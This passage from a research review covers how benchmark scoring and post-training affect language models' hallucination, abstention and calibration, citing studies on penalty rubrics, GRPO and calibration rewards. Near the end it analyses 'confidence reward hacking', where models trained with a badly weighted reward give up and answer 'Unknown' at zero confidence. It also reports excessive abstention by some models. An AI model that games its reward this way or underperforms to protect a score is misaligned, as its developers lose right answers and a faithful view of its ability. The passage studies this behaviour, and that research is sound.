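| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

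The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, but raises every score in the other three columns. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

The gains with a stated rubric and no penalty came from a different method. The instructions forbade abstaining, so each model instead picked the better of its two answers. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore shows that a second answer can help a model guess, but not that abstaining can improve accuracy.

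The second column also shows that the check improves scores under a penalty even when the penalty is not stated. Stating the penalty changes how the models behave without the check. Announcing a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5, the most cautious of the four, benefited most from the instruction to guess, which raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46.

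Kalai and colleagues also tested penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, under which a model should answer only if it is more than 75% or 90% likely to be right, respectively. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at both penalties, which is worse than if they had abstained every time. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the first penalty, and fewer than 90% at the second.

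The check improved these scores too. Even without a rubric stating a penalty, Gemini 3 Pro with the check got 61% right and 9% wrong, which would have earned about 0.34 at a penalty of 3. Comparing two answers thus worked much better than telling the model to abstain below 75% confidence, which suggests that the check can add a lot of information.

### Do models act on a stated penalty?

Other researchers have found that models respond even less to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and stated a penalty for errors that varied from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer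 only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold rule for the models, replacing each answer with an abstention if the model's stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. With scores divided by 1 + L to make them comparable across penalties, GPT-5 nano's average rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that they didn't use when deciding whether to answer. But none of the ten models reached zero, the score for never answering, because their confidence was much too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with an ECE of 0.50.

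*I-CALM* (Zong, Li et al., April 2026) reported that telling models the payoffs for their answers changes what they do. The researchers used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. Their prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also asked for the model's confidence and listed principles such as truthfulness and humility. If the model abstained, a second prompt made it guess, so the researchers could see what it would have answered.

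With a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full I-CALM prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of its answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. When the payoffs were removed from the prompt, the model answered 76% of the questions. When the request for confidence was removed, it answered only 25% and withheld many more right answers.

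The model still did not follow the payoffs closely. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4, so answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 70%. Only about 64% of the model's answers were right, and it earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining.

Zong and colleagues also tested more extreme payoffs. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left the share of given answers that were wrong at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut this share to 29%, but the model also withheld about a third of its right answers. With that reward, a model maximising its points would always have abstained, because no answer could earn more than 1.

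Both studies tested GPT-5 mini, and their results are consistent. The model hardly responds to the size of the penalty, but it does respond to a reward for abstaining. This helps to explain why Kalai and colleagues, whose rubric rewards abstentions more as the threshold rises, saw a larger response than Wang and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues also stated the threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues left the models to work it out and asked them for their "best answer", which may have encouraged guessing. It is not clear which difference matters most. Kalai and colleagues report similar results from a small trial that used penalties instead of rewards, which suggests that the reward is not the whole explanation.

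Such a rubric also depends on models acting on the stated threshold, which some small models don't do. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave Kalai and colleagues' rubric to 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should increase abstention, lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

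Moon also checked whether the models failed because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked it whether to give the answer or abstain under the rubric. On a measure where following the threshold scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about 3 points.

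Some larger models partly follow an instructed confidence threshold for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when its own confidence was lower. But large models can also be too cautious. According to Moon, the same research found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

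A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has followed a rubric. An evaluation needs to test several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as they rise and whether its remaining answers are right often enough. The commercial models in these studies are all older than the current leaders on AA-Omniscience, and the newer models may respond better.

For an application that needs a particular level of reliability now, it seems safer to have a program apply the threshold. Moon did this with P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, after adjusting it on questions with known answers. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the program answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. But when Moon applied an adjustment made on general trivia to PopQA, the program answered too often at the 75% threshold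 and scored worse than if it had never answered.

Training may eventually make such a program unnecessary. He and colleagues trained a small model that abstained about 19% of the time when the stated accuracy target was 10%, and about 49% of the time when it was 90%. At the 90% target, though, only about 81% of its answers were right.

### Objections to open rubrics

People rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be, and Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests are more realistic in this respect. They also point out that a test with hidden, question-specific penalties could measure whether a model recognises by itself that, for example, a mistake about a weight limit is serious, though assigning those penalties would be difficult. An open rubric cannot measure this because it states the penalty. It better fits the situation of a company that builds a product on a model, which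 could set a confidence threshold once in the model's standing instructions without involving users.

A model could also learn to be careful only when given a rubric. One of Moon's experiments shows how narrow such learning can be. He trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to answer or abstain according to stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, it then answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to at least 93%. Training on four thresholds made abstention rise more regularly with the threshold, but adding the same sentence undid that effect too.

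This was one training method on one small model, and larger models may learn more general habits. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions when given no rubric, so a model can be cautious without being told how it will be scored. But no one has shown that training with open rubrics produces this caution. A benchmark could guard against the problem by varying the wording of its rubric and including some questions without one.

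The harder problem is that people often give answers that are neither complete nor abstentions. Someone asked for a birthday might truthfully say "sometime in autumn", or give a date and add that they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues sort answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", which doesn't cover such replies, and they call their own scheme "a false trichotomy". It also treats all errors alike, whether a date is wrong by a day or a century. In a long text such as a biography, one false sentence would make the whole answer wrong. For this reason, Ravikumar limits his proposals to questions with short, definite answers, and regards long texts and tasks with many steps as unsolved.

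He also responds to the objection that developers have already reduced hallucinations without reforming the main benchmarks. He argues that later training can undo these improvements, and cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. That figure comes from only two pairs of models, and Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate in November 2026 supports the objection, since Google produced a cautious model while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Changing the benchmarks may help, but it doesn't appear to be necessary for progress on short factual questions.

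### Who has changed their scoring?

By late 2026, the clearest examples of scoring that takes account of abstention were in tests of factual knowledge. Ravikumar, writing in September 2026, names two examples, AA-Omniscience and FACTS. AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and FACTS, a factuality leaderboard introduced in 2025, reports both accuracy and how often models hedge. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 included a net score that penalizes wrong answers, while Google's announcement of Gemini 3 followed the older practice of using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result.

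These error penalties are only part of the proposal. Neither Ravikumar nor Kalai and colleagues name an established leaderboard that has switched its main score to open rubrics. Ravikumar says that the dominant benchmarks still give no credit for abstaining, but his examples are MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. These are old tests, so they provide little evidence about the benchmarks developers compete on in 2026.

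AA-Omniscience is also the kind of separate test that Kalai and colleagues expected to have little influence. Only three of 36 models scored above zero at its launch, and scores have risen considerably since. Part of that gain comes from models' greater knowledge, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much the test led developers to train for caution. Still, AA-Omniscience shows that a hallucination test can become prominent enough that developers want to do well on it.

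Applying open rubrics to established benchmarks is technically easy. For GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two of the ten benchmarks in the survey, He and colleagues put confidence targets into the prompts, and Wang and colleagues announced penalties on Humanity's Last Exam. The main drawback for a leaderboard is that new scores would no longer be comparable with old ones. Ravikumar suggests correcting the answer keys first, then publishing both scores for a time, and making the new score the main one only after it has been shown to change the rankings in ways that matter. One review found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions, and a model that rightly doubts a faulty question should not lose points to one that repeats the mistake.

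## Why does later training make models overconfident, and can that be avoided?

A benchmark that penalises wrong answers gives developers a reason to train for caution, and pretraining may already provide part of the confidence signal they need. Yona and colleagues point to growing evidence that a model is well calibrated after pretraining and loses some of that calibration in post-training. They call for training methods that preserve it while still teaching the model to be safe and follow instructions, which they list as an open problem.

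### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretrained models usually give calibrated probabilities for the next token, but later training on human feedback often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 is the best-known early example. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, among other works, for these findings.

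Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether something similar holds for free-form answers. They measured output consistency by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. They ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems. When pretrained models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with less than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

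The explanation lies in how pretraining scores predictions. A model that gave probability q to the text that actually came next receives a penalty of −ln q. Suppose that on some kind of question it puts 70% on one answer and 30% on another, but the 70% answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.696, and shifting to 60% and 40% would lower this to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its penalty. They assume that training finds all the easy adjustments, and have only partial theoretical support for this.

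The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict its likely answers before it writes its first word, and on a hard maths problem it usually can't. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated on maths, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, even though many samples gave a different answer.

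Yona and colleagues matched their simulation of abstention to a calibration plot from Nakkiran and colleagues, and the result suggests that even a well-calibrated model that kept this signal intact could lose many right answers by abstaining. The kind of damage post-training does also matters, because relabelling can correct inflated confidence but can't restore a lost ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

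### Training on preferences

In preference training, people or another model compare two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers often train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A rater who can't check a fact may choose the response that sounds more certain. If this happens often, the reward model will score confident-sounding responses higher whether or not they are right, and the language model will learn to sound confident. Yona and colleagues discuss the view that these models are so decisive partly because users prefer decisive answers. This is plausible, but they present it as a possible objection to their proposal, not as a measured effect.

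Preference training also changes how often a model gives each answer, so a preference for assured wording cannot be the whole explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. A version then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, was significantly miscalibrated. Fine-tuning on examples penalizes excess confidence in the same way as pretraining, whereas DPO has no such penalty for giving an answer more often than it is right.

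### Rewarding only right answers

For maths and programming, developers often let a program check each final answer, and reward the model with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is correct, but has learned that on such questions A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. If it answers A with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

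The expected reward is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model to answer A every time, whereas pretraining would have kept q at 0.6. Ten samples would then all agree on an answer that is right 60% of the time. They would also all agree on a question where the model's best answer is right 95% of the time, so output consistency could no longer be used to distinguish the two questions.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue formally for this concentration, but their argument is weaker than they suggest. They state that the best policy must put all its probability on a single correct response, but their appendix shows that spreading the probability over several correct responses earns the same reward. The pressure to concentrate is clearer when the model doesn't know which answer is correct, as with A and B.

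Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on maths problems with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy on five maths benchmarks also rose, from 49% to 60%, which improved the ECE from 0.31 to 0.25. To isolate overconfidence, they also calculated the ECE using only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, and this figure rose from 0.31 to 0.36 during training.

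The model's stated confidence changed differently. Its overconfidence fell from 0.43 to 0.36 as accuracy rose, but its AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, close to chance. On average, the model's stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy, but it was almost useless for finding errors. Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained, so the experiment shows the effect of further reinforcement learning and does not measure how much of the original pretraining signal had survived.

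### How GRPO can reward exaggeration

GRPO can also produce overconfidence when the reward favours honest probabilities. The algorithm samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced a bias to dividing by the standard deviation when computing the advantage. They asked models for the probability of a partly random yes-or-no outcome and set the reward to the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, which is a proper scoring rule.

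Suppose the event happens 70% of the time, and half of the predictions in a group are 80% and half are 90%. Without the division, a 90% prediction has an advantage of 0.06 when the event happens and −0.35 when it doesn't. Its average advantage is about −0.06, so training correctly makes it less likely. With the division, the advantage becomes 1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so training favours 90% over the more accurate 80%. The larger penalty for being confidently wrong should restrain exaggeration, but the division makes it the same size as the gain for being right.

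In a simulation, GRPO drove every prediction to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on real biological data to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. GRPO gave an ECE of 0.292, and removing the division cut this to 0.036. PPO and RLOO, two algorithms that don't use the division, did about equally well. The AUROC also improved, from 0.69 to 0.72. Accuracy was almost the same in every case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

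This fix takes little work, but it helps only where the reward already favours honest probabilities. It would not help the model that has to choose between A and B, since always answering A still earns the most. The experiments also cover forecasts of chance events, not confidence in factual answers, although Bereket and Leskovec note that one can treat "Is this answer right?" as a forecast too.

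### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, uses reinforcement learning to improve the answers as usual but trains the model's stated confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A reward for correctness trains only the reasoning and answer, and a reward for accurate confidence trains only the number.

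The confidence reward is higher the closer the model's stated confidence is to a target. The target is the average of the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for each right answer and 0.375 for each wrong one. The table gives average results for stated confidence on the five maths benchmarks. RLCR adds a Brier-score term to a single reward for the whole response.

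| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR, one combined reward | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO, separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

DCPO is barely better calibrated than RLCR, and its main advantage is higher accuracy. On programming tasks, it matched GRPO's average accuracy and reduced the ECE from 0.287 to 0.175. It worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B, an older and weaker model, where the ECE remained between 0.20 and 0.37 on every maths benchmark.

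Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage to removing a conflict. Correct responses tend to have higher confidence, so making them more likely also raises the confidence of a model that is already overconfident. Their proof treats accuracy as fixed, but higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Including this effect and measuring miscalibration by the squared gap eliminates the conflict they derive. Their experiment is better evidence than the proof. When they removed the separation and kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and the ECE doubled to 0.258.

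Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, object that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. In the example with six right answers out of eight, a model that can't tell which of its attempts are right should state 75%. But stating 87.5% is on average 0.125 away from the targets, compared with about 0.19 for 75%, so the reward favours overconfidence. Squaring the distance would remove this bias, because the targets average 75%.

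Ma and colleagues also tried adding a confidence classifier after GRPO, but it reached an AUROC of only 0.58. They concluded that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representations. The result doesn't establish this, because the classifier used token probabilities rather than the model's activations. A probe trained on the activations might still have found a confidence signal.

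### Training for several answers

Another remedy is to have the model give several answers instead of one. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in one response, with a probability for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the three probabilities. A model that is unsure between A and B can then list both, at 60% and 40%, instead of suppressing B.

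They tested this on medical cases that often allow several diagnoses, against a model trained with RLCR to give one answer and sampled three times. Training the model to give several answers raised the average number of correct diagnoses in a set of three from 0.65 to 0.77 and cut the text generated from 1,378 tokens to 510. But the accuracy of the top answer fell from 55% to 43%. Confidence in that answer was well calibrated for both, with an ECE of 0.01 for the new method and 0.02 for RLCR. In this test, the benefit was therefore the extra diagnoses, which help a doctor deciding what to test for but not someone who reads only the top answer.

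On programming problems, the new method raised the accuracy of the top answer from 27% to 48%. Its confidence was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.37, though that was better than RLCR's 0.53.

The method did worst on questions from which Puri and colleagues had removed some of the information needed to answer. Each question had one right answer, and the model's three answers included it less than 30% of the time. Yet the model tended to give the three probabilities that added up to 100%, which left no chance that all of them were wrong. The ECE of its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for RLCR. A model trained this way may need an explicit option for "none of these".

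DCPO and training for several answers both teach the model to state new probabilities, rather than preserving the pretraining signal in the sense that Yona and colleagues propose. To test preservation, researchers could measure how well output consistency separates correct from incorrect answers (its AUROC) in a pretrained model, then repeat the measurement on the same questions after each stage of post-training.

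### Reasoning models that express confidence better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, state their confidence more reliably than ordinary chat models. This is the opposite of what one might expect if reinforcement learning damages confidence. The study used six sets of questions to compare six reasoning models with chat models built on the same foundations. Each model gave an answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every confidence measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

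The improvement seems to come from the reasoning text. Yoon and colleagues stopped reasoning models partway through and found that the models' confidence was generally more accurate the later they were stopped. They also edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning to remove places where it considered alternatives or went back on a step, which raised its ECE on trivia questions from 0.04 to 0.16. Ordinary chat models improved after seeing three examples of such reasoning in the prompt, and GLM-4's ECE on trivia fell from 0.15 to 0.03. Forcing models to reason for longer did not reliably help.

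These results are compatible with the evidence of damage, because the studies compare different models and read confidence from different places.

| Study | Models compared | Source of confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Pretrained and post-trained | Output consistency | Many post-trained models overconfident |
| Ma and colleagues | One model before and after GRPO | Token probabilities and stated numbers | Token probabilities more overconfident, stated numbers less able to separate right from wrong |
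| Yoon and colleagues | Chat models and reasoning models | Stated levels, after reasoning | Reasoning models better calibrated |

Yoon and colleagues did not include pretrained models in their comparison, so their results cannot show whether reasoning models kept the confidence signal from pretraining. A model's answers to a repeated question could become too uniform even as its written reasoning gives it better grounds for stating how confident it is.

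Yona and colleagues add that reasoning models express confidence better "even while hallucinating more". The hallucination claim comes from other studies, which looked at how often models give false answers or fail to abstain. Yoon and colleagues instead scored an answer and a confidence level for every question, so a model could make more errors and still do better by marking them as doubtful. In one of their comparisons, on unambiguous factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 43% wrong, compared with 36% for GLM-4, but its stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64).

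## Which rewards teach a model to state accurate confidence?

Reasoning can improve the confidence a model states, but developers can also train the number itself by making the reward depend on it. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and receives f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c)

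Training for correctness alone sets f(c) to 1 and g(c) to 0. The average reward is then p whatever confidence the model states, so the reward does nothing to make c accurate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way and then asked for its confidence. Its answers were right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by saying 100% every time.

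### Adding the Brier score

Their own method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness:

f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)²

g(c) = −c²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. The expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so the average reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The model then earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance, giving A with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while giving B with 40% confidence earns 0.16.

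To test this, Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only correctness, and with a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The "other tasks" are six sets of questions on trivia, maths, science and common sense that were not used in training.

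| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA but lowered its accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from learning the average success rate. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.24. The token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness were badly calibrated, but they separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72.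 RLCR has a clearer advantage on the other tasks, where those token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.60.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still high. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

The results on maths were similar. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR had the same accuracy as correctness-only training (73%) and reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Here the second model matched RLCR's calibration and was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. When the model was first fine-tuned on 500 sample analyses of uncertainty, RLCR also reached 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped from 51% to 44%.

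The written analysis of uncertainty improves calibration less than the reward does. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses became less than half as long. When they asked the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### When a wrong answer earns more

The weight on the Brier score matters. Suppose a developer doubles it to get better calibration. Honest confidence then earns on average

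p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

A model that tries its best and reports its true chance p of being right gets a negative reward on average whenever p is below 0.5. With a 30% chance of being right, it loses 0.12 on average, but it would lose nothing by writing nonsense and reporting 0%. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome makes the problem worse, because the average reward is then negative whenever p is below about 0.65.

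Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and set out three conditions that rule it out:

- *Interpretability*: as c rises, the reward for a right answer rises and the reward for a wrong answer falls.
- *Proper scoring*: for every p, the average reward is highest when c equals p.
- *Best effort*: when the model reports c = p, its average reward rises with p.

Best effort can be checked from the honest average, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). When the scoring is proper, the average's rate of change is f(p) − g(p), because the other terms cancel. Best effort therefore fails if a right answer earns less than a wrong one at some confidence. Since f rises and g falls, it is enough to compare them at zero confidence. With RLCR, both are 0 there, so best effort holds. With the doubled Brier score, a right answer at zero confidence loses a full point and a wrong one loses nothing, so best effort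 fails.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA with some sources missing. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Reward | HotpotQA with gaps, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
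| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness and logarithm | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |

On HotpotQA with gaps, training with the doubled Brier score reduced the number of right answers by 15% on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This resembles honest abstention, and the expected reward, p(2p − 1), is positive exactly when p exceeds 50%, which is also the threshold for answering on a test that deducts one point per error. But a developer who wanted only to improve calibration would have lost many right answers, and the calibration error would not have revealed the loss, because a wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated.

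The theory does not explain why the damage varied so much between datasets, and Tan and colleagues leave the question open. On BigMath, doubling the Brier score did almost no harm, even on questions the model got right only a third of the time. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero even on the easy questions, where correctness-only training reached 53%. Perhaps the model started below 50% on nearly all of DeepMath, gave up early, and then never produced the correct answers that would have received a higher reward.

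A logarithmic reward can still work if its weight is small enough. When Tan and colleagues cut the weight to about 0.19 and kept confidence from falling below about 0.5%, accuracy matched that of correctness-only training.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes another solution, which is to reward only the confidence the model states in an answer it has already given. The model cannot increase its reward by making the answer worse, so a proper scoring rule needs no extra reward for correctness. But this training doesn't improve the answers.

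### Rewards as averages over thresholds

All the rewards that meet Tan and colleagues' conditions have a common form, which extends the average over abstention thresholds that yields the Brier score. Answering at threshold t earns p − t on average, and the model answers whenever c is above t. If some thresholds count for more than others, with weights v(t), the total average reward is

∫₀ᶜ (p − t) v(t) dt

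Raising c adds positive amounts to the total while t is below p and negative amounts once t is above p, so the total is highest when c equals p. The total also rises with p. Any positive weights therefore reward both honesty and effort.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives two rewards by averaging over thresholds in this way. Equal weights give RLCR's reward. Weights proportional to 1 ÷ [t(1 − t)], which emphasise thresholds near 0 and 1, give a logarithmic reward that is safe as long as the range stops just short of 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues prove the converse, that every reward meeting their conditions is an average of this kind plus a fixed amount for a right answer and a fixed amount, no larger, for a wrong one.

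The weights also determine which errors in stated confidence lower the reward most. Giving high thresholds more weight penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it. For example, the weight 1 ÷ (1 − t) gives f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c). If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13 compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. With RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04.

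Unequal penalties for overstated and understated confidence wouldn't affect a model that always found the best confidence, but training is imperfect, and a model's errors tend to fall on the side that the reward penalizes less. Tan and colleagues tested eight rewards on three small models and found this pattern on nearly every dataset. Correctness-only training left the models most overconfident, and the rewards that punished overstatement most heavily left them least overconfident. Developers therefore have some control over which way a model errs, which is useful when one kind of error is more harmful.

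However, satisfying the conditions did not always protect accuracy. The reward with f(c) = c satisfies them, but training with it produced 29% right answers on hard DeepMath questions, compared with 42% when training rewarded correctness alone. One likely reason is that it gives little incentive to improve a weak answer. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, raising that chance by one percentage point adds 0.010 to the average reward under correctness-only training, 0.006 under RLCR and less than 0.004 under the f(c) = c reward. A larger fixed reward for right answers would strengthen the incentive without rewarding the model for misstating its confidence.

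Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. With equal weights, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after correctness-only training and 0.71 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Training with equal weights also gave slightly higher accuracy than correctness-only training, 40% compared with 36%.

Wu and colleagues present the comparison with GPT-5 as fair because AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy, but GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, and the ones it missed may have been harder to recognise as failures. GPT-5 also had no special training for this task. On SimpleQA's factual questions, which neither model was specially trained for, GPT-5's AUROC was 0.84 and the small model's was 0.70, up from 0.56 before its training. But the small model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, and its calibration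 error was 0.46.

Some training algorithms produce a confidence estimate as a by-product. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and when the reward is 1 or 0, this prediction estimates p. On BeyondAIME, the critic had a calibration error of 0.06, better than the 0.18 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA it did worse, at 0.67.

### Training the decision to abstain

A developer can reward the model's decision about whether to answer, without asking it to state a confidence number. Wu and colleagues first tried this by putting a confidence threshold in each prompt and deducting the matching penalty for errors, but the model ignored the threshold. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once.

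He and colleagues found a simpler cause in GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can also reward exaggerated forecasts. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets four right. After the division, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1, whether the penalty for errors is 0.1 or 9. The threshold can affect the result only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

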